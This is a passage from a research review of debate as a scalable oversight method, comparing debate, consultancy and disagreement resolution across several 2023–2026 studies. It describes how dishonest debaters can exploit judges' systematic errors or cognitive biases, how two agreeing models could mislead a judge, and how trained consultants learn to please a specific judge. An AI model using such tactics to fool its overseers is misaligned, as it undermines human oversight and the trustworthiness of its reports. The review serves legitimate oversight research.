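In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026), a proposer writes a solution and a critic says whether it agrees. Neither may change its position later. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker judge decides whether the solution is right. In the baseline, open consultancy, the proposer defends the same solution without a critic.

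The team used 976 competitive programming problems, whose solutions must pass hidden tests, and the 120 puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a transformation, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

They scored judges by macro-F1, which combines two measures of a judge's verdicts. For right solutions, precision is the share of the judge's approvals that are deserved, and recall is the share of right solutions that the judge approves. Then

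F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 for wrong solutions uses the same formula, with rejections in place of approvals, and macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. Suppose 60 of 100 solutions are right and a judge approves all 100. The judge's accuracy is 60%, but its F1 is 0.75 for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.375. Because macro-F1 penalizes indiscriminate approval, it suits an experiment on consultancy, where judges tend to approve too many solutions.

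The table shows the share of problems each model solved alone and the difference debate made, in macro-F1 points on a 100-point scale. The numbers in the Qwen and gpt-oss names are the models' sizes in billions of parameters.

| Task | Proposer and critic (solved alone) | Judge (solved alone) | Debate's lead over consultancy, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
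| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

On the first three pairings, debate reduced the rate at which judges approved wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with consultancy, and judges rejected right solutions about as often under both. A critic could name an input that would make a program fail, or an example grid that the proposed rule did not fit.

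Elasky and colleagues also showed judges the solution with no defence, the closest equivalent here to direct judging. Adding the critic's opening statement to the bare solution raised macro-F1 by 18.5, 17.7 and 14.0 points on the same three pairings. Debate therefore beat the judge's unaided check as well as consultancy, which Kenton and colleagues had not been able to show convincingly. The critic did not always help in the same way. Opus 4.5 rejected too many correct solutions when judging alone, and the critic's opening raised its approval of them by 33 points.

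### Why it worked for three pairings and not the other two

Elasky and colleagues propose a two-part condition: the critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of merely reporting them.

Whether debate helped matched how much better the critic was than the judge at classifying solutions. In the two pairings where debate failed, the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than the judge, and the critic in the smaller Qwen pairing was only 0.7 points better. The difference in results could not be explained by models being better at checking solutions than at producing them, because that was true of every pairing.

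To test the second part, the researchers reviewed transcripts and counted how often judges who reached a correct verdict had worked through the problem themselves. Where debate helped, judges had done so in 88% to 100% of cases, with or without a critic. The rate fell from 82% after consultancy to 31% after debate for the gpt-oss judge, and from 67% to 53% for the smallest Qwen judge.

The five pairings cannot separate these two explanations, because both parts of the condition held in three and both failed in two. Five pairings are also too few to establish a rule. Both puzzle pairings used more capable commercial models, so general ability may explain some of the pattern. These rates count only correct verdicts, so they are weak evidence of what a judge does when the critic is mistaken.

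A further test changed the judge but kept the transcripts. The table shows macro-F1 on the programming problems with Qwen3.5-122B as proposer and critic.

| What the judge sees | Qwen3.5-35B judge, original instructions | Qwen3.5-35B judge, simpler instructions | Qwen3.5-122B judge, original instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 0.661 | 0.746 | 0.801 |
| Solution and the proposer's defence | 0.692 | 0.774 | 0.805 |
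| Solution and the critic's opening | 0.846 | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| Full debate | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.837 |

Debate's lead over consultancy fell from 14.0 points with the smaller judge to 3.3 with a judge as large as the debaters. Debate got no worse, but the larger judge needed less help. Simpler instructions for the smaller judge also cut the lead, to 7.3 points. The original instructions told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to trace an example by hand, which seems to have made the smaller judge reject correct solutions when there was no critic. The researchers treat 7.3 points as the safer estimate for the smaller judge.

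The bottom two rows also show that rebuttals added nothing. On all three successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict after the critic's opening as after the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. A developer using debate to label answers could stop after one independent critique. Rebuttals might still be useful in training, because a debater who expects a reply has a reason to be careful, but these experiments did not involve any training.

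Scores with a critic hardly depend on the judge or its instructions, and on the successful pairings they stay within 3 points of the critic's own score. This suggests that judges mostly adopted the critic's view. In a later online account of the work, the researchers accept that the judge may largely be rubber-stamping the critic, even though it was instructed to verify. In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Part of that drop is expected because problems the critic gets wrong are probably harder for the judge too.

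### Is a critic who can agree still a debater?

In the online discussion, a researcher who had worked on the earlier debate experiments objected that this protocol is closer to an elaborate grading procedure than to adversarial debate. The critic reasons privately before choosing its side, both speakers then see that reasoning, and nobody has to argue for a falsehood. The researcher granted that open consultancy may be the more realistic baseline, but argued that scalable oversight has to work when a model is trying to mislead the judge, so researchers need to test that case.

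Elasky and colleagues agreed that their debates were not adversarial. They had wanted a fair comparison with open consultancy, and said they hoped to train models under both adversarial and cooperative rules. In the cooperative version, the proposer and critic would compete for reward whenever they disagreed. If they agreed, they would receive nothing when right and a penalty when wrong, so they could not gain by approving each other's mistakes.

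Given this objection, the results show only that a weak judge benefits from a competent critic who is trying to be accurate. A judge who follows such a critic closely might follow a deceptive one just as closely, and nothing in the experiment protects against that. Training with the proposed penalty would also require someone to know when both speakers are wrong, and overseers lack that information on the problems debate is meant for.

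The same researcher worried that macro-F1 might overstate debate's advantage, because it favours balanced verdicts and judges approve more readily after consultancy. Elasky and colleagues answer this concern convincingly. They calculated that random verdicts with the same approval rates would give debate a lead of about one point on the larger Qwen pairing, far below the 14 they had measured. Ordinary accuracy also rose on the three successful pairings, by 7.6, 10.8 and 10.9 percentage points.

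Another reader pointed out that the critic and judge always came from the same model family. They might understand each other unusually well, or share blind spots that a critic from another company would expose. The researchers thought shared blind spots were more likely and planned to test pairings from different families.

They have since added competition mathematics, where debate beat consultancy for the larger Qwen pairing and also for gpt-oss, which had not benefited on programming. But the gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 after debate, 0.682 after consultancy and 0.750 when it saw only the solution. The proposer's defence had misled the judge in consultancy, and debate returned it to about the score it reached with no arguments. Debate's lead over consultancy can therefore arise because consultancy misleads the judge, even when the consultant chooses its own answer.

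### Experts who settle their disagreement

If judges cannot follow a dispute between abler experts, the experts might do better to resolve it themselves. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, borrow this idea from human mediation. Their protocol starts with two models that have independently given different answers:

1. Each expert reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, the premise or step on which the disagreement depends.
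2. Each reconsiders how confident it is, and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's.
3. They stop when they agree, or after five turns.
4. The judge reads the exchange and gives a final answer.

In the debates used for comparison, the experts had to defend their first answers for all five turns. The questions came from GPQA, the larger SuperGPQA and the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers kept 620 cases in which exactly one expert was right at the start. The expert pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. Two small models, GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B, judged the debates.

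| Protocol | Judge's accuracy, first pair | Judge's accuracy, second pair | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judging | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| The better expert alone, no judge | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

One of the two experts always began with the right answer, so a judge choosing between them at random would score 50%. After debate, the judges did no better than chance. Reading two separate arguments helped them more than reading the same experts' replies to each other. Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of experts, judge and question set, and clearly in eight.

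Whether debate or disagreement resolution worked better depended on the judge's ability. Jiang and colleagues used the first pair of experts, added GPT-4 as a stronger judge, and divided the judges into three groups by how well they answered alone. Disagreement resolution scored 6.3 points higher than debate for the weakest group, but 3.7 and 2.8 points lower for the other two. The researchers suggest that stronger judges can learn from opposing arguments, while weaker ones find an agreed answer easier to handle.

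However, the judge had almost nothing to do. The experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o mini accepted what they had agreed on in 605 of 607. Its accuracy is therefore approximately

P(experts agree on the right answer) + q × P(experts still disagree)

where q is the judge's chance of choosing correctly between them. The second term could add at most about 4 points, so these scores mostly measure how well the experts corrected each other. The second pair did this well, and the judge ended up slightly more accurate than the better expert alone. With the first pair, the judge would have done better by simply trusting Claude.

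The main danger is what the paper calls an agreement trap, where the expert who was right gives in and both settle on the wrong answer. GPT-4o changed its answer especially often. About half of its changes were from a wrong answer to the right one, and 36% were from the right answer to a wrong one. For the first pair, GPT-4o mini's scores imply that roughly two in five discussions ended in a trap. On Humanity's Last Exam, that pair led judges to the right answer less than 40% of the time.

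When an opponent cannot switch sides, the judge at least still hears a case for the right answer. Jiang and colleagues assume that both experts are trying to find the truth, and say that debate and disagreement resolution are similarly vulnerable if one is not. Their results don't support that claim, since no expert in the study was dishonest. A judge who accepts nearly every agreement would also accept one that two models had reached to deceive it. Irving and colleagues gave this risk as the reason for making debaters compete.

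### What predicts whether debate will help

These experiments suggest that debate helps a judge who is worse than the critic at assessing the answer but can check a specific objection to it. Gemma 7B, and perhaps the small judges in Jiang and colleagues' debates, had much to gain from debate but could not use the arguments. Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging debates between copies of itself, could follow the arguments but had little to gain. The judges in the successful 2026 pairings fall between these two cases.

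A developer could measure the critic's lead over the judge in advance only on questions with known answers. That lead might be quite different on questions whose answers nobody can check, so Elasky and colleagues advise testing on problems as close as possible to the intended use.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, examined the judge's ability more systematically, using debates on TruthfulQA between models of varying general capability. The judge's performance rose with its general capability. The debaters' performance stayed flat as they became more capable, which Engels and colleagues expected because debaters compete with each other. They take this as a promising sign that a model specialised in oversight could remain effective against very persuasive ones. But a more capable judge would also answer more of these questions correctly alone, so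 the judge's improvement does not show how much the debate helped. The experiment also assumes that the debaters really oppose each other. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, debate had the highest success rate of the study's four oversight games at the same skill gap, but success became rarer in all four as the supervised model grew stronger.

Some apparent conflicts between the studies come from different comparisons. Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy on all the text tasks, while Elasky and colleagues found no difference on two of five pairings. Kenton's consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, whereas Elasky's defended its own solution. A stronger judge gained less from debate in Elasky and colleagues' experiments but handled debate relatively well in Jiang and colleagues'. Both findings can be true, because a stronger judge needs a critic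 less but can make better use of one.

The results on double consultancy, where the judge hears two separate experts, are harder to reconcile. It beat debate by nearly 8 points in Jiang and colleagues' study, but a second consultant did not help Elasky and colleagues' judges. One likely reason is that Jiang and colleagues used two different models chosen because they disagreed, while Elasky and colleagues used two copies of one model, and both copies could defend the same mistake. No study has yet tried both designs on the same questions.

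The studies agree more about replies. Kenton and colleagues found no benefit from extra rounds, Elasky and colleagues found none from rebuttals, and in Jiang and colleagues' debates the exchange seems to have made matters worse. These results fit the theory of debate poorly, as does Khan and colleagues' finding that quotations alone helped a judge more than quotations with arguments. One possible explanation is that all these debates were free-form, with no rule forcing the speakers to narrow the dispute to a step small enough for the judge to check. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines this format. Another possible explanation is that model judges follow an exchange poorly, in which case human judges might gain more from it. Kenton, Elasky, Jiang and their colleagues all used models as judges, so their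 experiments don't test this.

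## Can debate correct a judge who starts out wrong?

In the story experiments, judges had almost no basis for an opinion before the debate began. People who supervise AI systems will often already have an opinion, and they may accept an argument because they agree with its conclusion. This belief bias worried Irving and colleagues in 2018. Several studies have since recorded judges' beliefs before a debate and checked whether the debate moved the judges towards the truth.

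### Disputed claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had already checked against scientific papers. One such claim is that homemade cloth masks are worse than surgical ones at blocking viral aerosols.

The researchers picked 34 people with mainstream views about the pandemic and 34 sceptics from a pool of 650. Participants said whether each claim was true, took part in a debate or an assigned consultancy about it, and then answered again. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, played the debaters and consultants and could cite reference sources. Each exchange lasted three rounds, and participants could ask questions. The table shows how often participants were right before and after, based on 448 sessions under each protocol.

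| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Judges' final accuracy was 10 points higher after debate than after consultancy. The difference was 15 points for mainstream judges, but under 5 points and not statistically significant for sceptics (p = 0.2). Sceptics also improved after consultancy, and their gain from debate was only 2 points larger.

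However, the sceptics did not start out much more wrong than the other judges. Someone can distrust the scientific consensus on the pandemic and still judge most specific claims about masks or vaccines correctly. The answers that were wrong at the start are a better test. Mainstream judges corrected about 43% of these after debate and 42% after consultancy. But they abandoned 13% of their initially correct answers after debate, compared with 36% after consultancy.

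Consultancy did so much damage because a lone consultant can persuade judges whether the consultant is right or wrong. Judges who started out wrong changed sides 75% of the time when the consultant was right, and judges who started out right changed sides 51% of the time when the consultant was wrong. A consultant who is right corrects more judges than a debate does, but the judge cannot tell when the consultant is right.

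Confident judges were harder to correct. Judges who were less than 40% sure of a wrong answer corrected it in 62% of debates, and those more than 70% sure did so in 33%. In consultancy, the figures were 54% and 42%, and neither difference between the protocols was significant. The sessions came from only 68 people, so they provide less information than if each had involved a different person.

### Questions about unfamiliar science

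Most people had heard a great deal about COVID-19 before the study. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues chose ten less familiar scientific and technological developments, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers and lab-grown embryo models, and analysed 507 human judgments across five experiments.

Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that people have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. This sorted them into judges with a right or a wrong general belief. They then chose between two specific statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it funded exploratory research and gave up because such flights were not viable. Each participant then took part in a single debate or consultancy with Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic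 model, and answered the specific question again.

| | Debate (92 judges) | Consultancy (80 judges) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.25% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.75% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Right answers lost | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Average confidence | 58% → 68% | 57% → 73% |

The improvement after debate was significant (p = 0.028), and the small decline after consultancy was not. But the debate group started at 41.3% and the consultancy group at 51.25%, so the debate group had more wrong answers to correct and fewer right ones to lose, which makes its gain look larger. At the rates in the table, the debate group would have reached about 63% if it had started at 51.25%, and the consultancy group would have reached about 47% if it had started at 41.3%. With equal starts, debate would therefore have finished 10 to 14 points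 ahead, which is less than the 19-point difference between the two groups' actual changes.

The final scores differ by only 9 points, which could easily be due to chance with groups this small (a simple test gives p of about 0.25). A score of 57.6% from 92 people is also not clearly better than guessing between two statements.

The improvement after debate doesn't seem to come only from judges guessing again, which can also raise the accuracy of a group that starts below 50%. Of the 23 judges who changed their answers after debate, 19 moved to the right answer, compared with the 13 or 14 expected if they had switched at random. After consultancy, 34 judges switched and 16 moved to the right answer, almost exactly the number expected from random switching.

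In both studies, debate corrected wrong answers about as often as assigned consultancy did and misled far fewer people who had started out right. This is an advantage for a training signal, but a narrower one than the title of Carro and colleagues' paper suggests. With debate, judges who held a wrong general belief went from 20% to 44% correct on the specific questions, so they were still wrong more often than right after reading the case for the truth.

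The lies in these debates were also fairly crude. The researchers required the dishonest debater to stay consistent with the false general statement. In the supersonic debate, it had to argue that nobody could ban something that "doesn't functionally exist", while its opponent pointed out that Concorde had entered commercial service in 1976. A debater free to choose a subtler lie might have done better.

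### Does a correction spread to related questions?

If a debate really changes someone's understanding of a subject, it should also help them answer other questions about it. Carro and colleagues tested this by giving 89 people a different question afterwards. For example, someone who had read the debate about American policy might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. That question is fairly easy for a reader who accepts that supersonic aircraft carried passengers.

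Judges were right 50.6% of the time on the question before the debate and 58.4% of the time on a different question after it. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit transfers, because judges scored almost the same when they answered the question they had read about. But the 95% interval for the second score runs from 49% to 67%, so the judges may have been guessing. The difference between the two debate groups is even less certain, with an interval from 15 points worse to 13 points better. Some of the second questions may also have been easier than the first ones.

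### Model judges with planted beliefs

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to eight language models. Most already answered most questions correctly without them, so there was little to correct. With the debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a decline that just missed statistical significance. Google's large commercial models barely changed. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, no better than chance.

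The researchers set the judges' starting views by instructing the models to hold either the right or the wrong general belief. With Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, debate raised accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was right and lowered it from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was wrong. Neither change was significant, but the direction matches the old worry that debate could reinforce a judge's bias. Consultancy lowered the same model's accuracy from 92% to 75% with the right belief and raised it from 11% to 21% with the wrong one. Debate did help Gemini 2.5 Pro when it started with the wrong belief, raising its accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%.

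It is hard to say what these results mean for real beliefs, because each model was instructed both to answer from its assigned point of view and to revise that view if given strong enough reasons. A model that kept the false belief may just have been following the first instruction.

Rahman and colleagues were more favourable about model judges, and saw their results as a sign that models could help to supervise advanced AI. After debates about COVID-19, models playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for models without such a role. Fact-checked claims about the pandemic were probably common in the models' training data, though, so the high score may reflect memorised answers.

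### Do models argue better for what they believe?

A debater defending a false answer is usually arguing against its own view. If models are more convincing when they argue for what they believe, the honest side may win for that reason, and it would lose this advantage on questions where the model is mistaken.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested this on subjective questions. The researchers recorded each model's own position, then had it argue for or against that position. The models were more persuasive when they argued for it. Oddly, when the researchers compared arguments in pairs, those against the model's position received higher ratings for quality.

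The study also let models choose a side after reading a description of a judge who disagreed with them, and they tended to choose the judge's side. In the 2018 proposal, debaters pick their own answers, so if both knew the judge believed a wrong answer, both might choose it, and nobody would argue for the correct one. A debater would gain by exposing the mistake only if the judge could be persuaded. The study used subjective questions, which have no correct answer, so it can't show how often models would abandon a position they had good evidence for.

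### When a debater can predict the judge's mistakes

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Geoffrey Irving, 2025) uses a simple model to separate random from systematic errors, both of which a safe procedure has to handle. In the model, a procedure M puts questions to a human judge H, whose answer to the same question may vary. M can correct for random errors by asking repeatedly and taking the most common answer, but this doesn't help when H is consistently wrong about a question.

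A dishonest debater can exploit errors that judges make consistently. Suppose judges are wrong about one in a thousand of the small claims on which a debate might end. This would hardly matter if debates ended on random claims, but the debaters decide where they end. For example, many people believe that heavy objects fall faster than light ones even in a vacuum. A debater who knows this can build a false argument that depends on it. The honest opponent identifies the false step, the debate narrows to that step, and a judge who shares the belief rules for the dishonest debater.

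Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) study this danger in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, so the judge has to be reliable on the worst claims a debater can steer towards, not just on average. Debaters may learn to steer this way without being taught, and in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) expect judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

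There is some direct evidence that rhetorical tricks can move human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had language models debate who committed the crime in four detective stories. One side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known bias, in one of four ways:

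- Anchoring relies on people giving too much weight to the information they meet first.
- Verbosity relies on people mistaking length for quality.
- Fallacies, such as a false choice between two options, rely on people overlooking bad reasoning.
- Jargon relies on people taking technical language as a sign of expertise.

Each of 369 people read one debate and named the culprit, with a small bonus for being right. The rewriting shifted verdicts towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was honest. The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

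The design probably exaggerates the danger in some respects. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had moved at least one of six model judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. More importantly, they left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the fallacy or explain the jargon as it normally would. But the design may also understate the danger, because the tricks were generic and a trained debater could adapt them to a particular judge.

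The 88 people who correctly identified which side had used a trick chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. An opponent who exposed the trick might therefore weaken it, although people who notice tricks may simply be more careful readers. People who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others who gave reasons.

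Judges were also right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of speaking order, but the honest side spoke first in the same two stories throughout, so those stories may just have been easier. Carro and colleagues' 2025 study found an advantage for the second speaker.

### What a jury can and cannot fix

"AI safety via debate" (2018) suggested having several judges vote as one remedy. Whether this works depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose each judge would answer 70% of the possible questions correctly. The table compares four ways they might get the other 30% wrong. In the last column, a dishonest debater who knows the judges' consistent errors chooses the question.

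| How the judges err | One judge | Majority of three | Majority of seven | Majority of three, liar chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random and independently | 70% | 78.4% | 87.4% | 78.4% |
| All wrong on the same 20% of questions, otherwise independently | 70% | 76.6% | 79.5% | 0% |
| All wrong on the same 30% of questions | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| Each wrong on a fixed 30%, but never a majority on the same question | 70% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

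With independent errors, three judges are all right with probability 0.7³ = 34.3%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. The liar cannot exploit these errors, because nobody can predict a random slip. In the second row, a jury of any size can be right at most 80% of the time, and the liar always chooses from the 20% of questions that fool every judge. In the last row, every judge has predictable weaknesses, but they vary enough that the liar cannot find a question that fools a majority.

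The last row describes an ideal, and people from different backgrounds may still share many errors. For example, people of any background can have the intuition that heavy objects fall faster, because it comes from ordinary experience. Choosing a varied jury helps more with political or professional bias than with mistakes that nearly everybody makes.

Model judges share many errors too. *SLMJury* (2026) gives the variance of a jury's average error as

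ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K

where K is the number of judges, ε is each judge's error rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0, seven judges reduce the variance to a seventh of one judge's. If ρ is 0.5, even an unlimited number cannot reduce it below half. In tests on marking answers right or wrong, the best jury of three scored 89.61% and the best single judge 89.55%.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports a similar problem in juries made up of copies of one model. Predictions of the juries' accuracy were typically off by 8 to 9 percentage points when they assumed independent votes, but by less than one point when they allowed for correlated errors.

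Human votes did better in Carro and colleagues' experiments. The researchers grouped 216 judges into 72 sets of three who had read the same debate. Majority decisions were correct in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, but that was only two more correct groups after the debate. The improvement from before to after the debate was significant with either method (p = 0.028).

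Much of that gain came from the debates. In the three experiments that supplied these judges, individual accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%. A majority vote of three independent judges, each right 59% of the time, would be right about 63% of the time, close to what the groups scored. The groups also happened to start lower than the individuals, which makes their improvement look larger.

After a debate, individual judges who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges in that analysis. But if judgments were weighted by confidence, a dishonest debater could exploit this by finding an error that people feel sure about.

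In two experiments, discussion after a debate did not significantly improve accuracy. In the first, groups of two to four people read a debate and then discussed it online for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. They were right 52.0% of the time before the debate, 63.0% after it and 62.2% after the discussion, though they became more confident. In the second, each person discussed the question with two language models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 50.5% to 54.3% after the debate and to 57.1% after the discussion, but neither increase was statistically significant.

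Whether discussion helped a panel of model judges depended on which models were on it. Discussing a debate raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, but lowered it from 50.9% to 48.1% in panels made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. In the panels of copies, judges in the minority gave in to the majority more often when they were right. With three judges, 25.8% of minority judges who were right gave up the correct answer, while 17.7% of those who were wrong adopted it. Accuracy fell more when the panel had to agree, from 49.0% to 44.0%.

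The researchers also told the models on the varied panels to adopt different personal backgrounds, so either the mix of models or the mix of backgrounds could explain the panels' success. They tested voting only on panels made up of copies of one model, where adding judges brought no reliable gain.

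## What happens when models are trained to win debates?

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, so experiments that train debaters test the original proposal most directly. Most later experiments only prompted finished models to argue, and those models never learned which arguments fool a particular judge. Training rewards a debater for every argument that wins, so the debater may learn to find better evidence, to exploit the judge's errors, or both.

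They also need a different measure of success. In the blog post that accompanies *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind follow the 2018 proposal and keep only the model's first answer after training, so the most important measure is how often that answer is right. The judge's accuracy matters because its verdicts determine what the model learns.

### Training debaters on hidden stories

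*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes an early attempt by the AI company Anthropic to train models to win debates. Two copies of a Claude 2 model argued for opposite answers to questions about stories from the QuALITY dataset, which the judge could not read. Each copy wrote a single argument without seeing the other's, because models in earlier attempts had failed to engage with their opponents. The judge's task therefore resembled double consultancy, although the two copies competed for reward.

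Each debater's reward was the score, or logit, that the judge model gave its answer minus the score it gave the opponent's answer. If the judge was 80% sure of answer A, the debater for A received ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, and the debater for B received about -1.39. Meanwhile, the judge learned to predict the right answers from the arguments.

On 500 questions kept out of training, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 74.7% after 25 training steps and to 77.7% after 50. A second judge, which trained on the same questions but saw no arguments, stayed at about 67%. The debaters also became more persuasive, but Radhakrishnan found no strong link between their skill and the judge's accuracy.

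All three accuracy figures are averages over the same set of debaters, so the improvement came from training the judge. That training used the correct answers, which overseers would not have. Radhakrishnan suggested training a judge on many tasks with known answers, freezing it, then testing whether debaters trained on a new task would lead it to the correct answers.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained the debaters but kept the judge fixed. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had first trained on human verdicts from the experiments by Michael et al. and Khan et al. Without this training, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although the consultants were right only half the time.

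The debater was a version of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters. It first learned to imitate existing debate transcripts, then trained by self-play:

1. The debater wrote two versions of a speech for the same side.
2. The debate continued from each version to its end, and the judge stated its confidence in the debater's answer.
3. Training made the debater more likely to write the version that had led to higher confidence.

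The third step used a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that adjusts a model to prefer one text to another. Ordinary DPO uses only which text won. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference, by setting the strength of the preference to

P(version 1 preferred to version 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(r₁ − r₂)))

where r₁ and r₂ are the judge's confidence after each version and γ is 7 for debate. If the two versions led to 70% and 50% confidence, training aimed for an 80% preference. If they led to 52% and 50%, it aimed for only 53%, so a trivial difference had little effect.

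The researchers trained consultants in the same way but without an opponent. Both kinds of model became more persuasive, but the judge became more accurate only in debate. The debater's win rate against versions of itself from other stages of training rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge believed the consultant in about half of consultancies, up from 36%.

| | Debater | Consultant |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the judge's accuracy during training | +4 percentage points | No clear change |
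| Change in the number of quoted words | +96% | −70% (barely significant) |
| Correlation between success with the trained judge and with an untrained GPT-4o judge | 0.98 | 0.51 |

The last row suggests that the consultant learned to please one judge, while the debater learned arguments that also persuaded another. By the end of training, 98% of what the consultant quoted in its second speech repeated quotations from its first. Repetition works equally well for true and false answers, so rewarding it cannot help the judge. An opponent with new evidence makes repetition less effective.

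The 4-point increase is about 17 of the 433 test questions. Rebuttals seem to have contributed little to the judge's accuracy. Averaged over all stages of training, the judge was right 77% of the time after debate, 75% after double consultancy and 68% after ordinary consultancy. It was also just as accurate when each debater gave only one speech. Having an opponent may still have mattered in training, because the consultants in double consultancy had learned to argue alone.

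Both studies assigned the debaters their answers, so they could not show whether training would make a model give the right one.

### Selecting the best arguments instead of training

Later experiments used a proposer and a critic, so the proposer could choose its own answer. Training both is expensive, so Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), at the research group Arcadia Alignment, looked for a way to predict the effects first. They used best-of-N sampling, which Khan and colleagues had used to make debaters more persuasive without training, but applied it to both players:

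1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to a problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique.
2. A weaker model read every combination and estimated how likely the solution was to be right.
3. The researchers calculated how each solution would fare against a critic that picked the most damaging of m critiques.
4. They then calculated how often a proposer that picked the most successful of n solutions would pick a correct one.

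Increasing n or m imitates more training for the proposer or the critic. With a pool of 50 solutions ranked from 1 (worst) to 50 (best), a proposer that draws n at random and keeps the best will choose the one ranked k with probability

(k/50)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/50)ⁿ

The judge's favourite has a 2% chance of being chosen if n is 1 and an 18% chance if n is 10. The researchers can therefore calculate the effect of more selection without generating new text. The debaters' text for the first pool still cost about $500 per problem, and the main experiment covered only 28 problems.

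Without a critic, more selection made the proposer's programs more convincing to the judge but less often correct. Adding a critic reversed this and reduced the loss of accuracy on formal mathematical proofs. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and on visual puzzles, but lowered it on the proofs. For programs and puzzles, the extra rounds helped more than giving the proposer a similar amount of extra text to think in, but for proofs the extra thinking helped more.

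Making the critic choose among more critiques had almost no effect on the proposer's accuracy. If that also held in real training, developers could use an ordinary prompted critic and train only the proposer, and they would have much less reason to use self-play.

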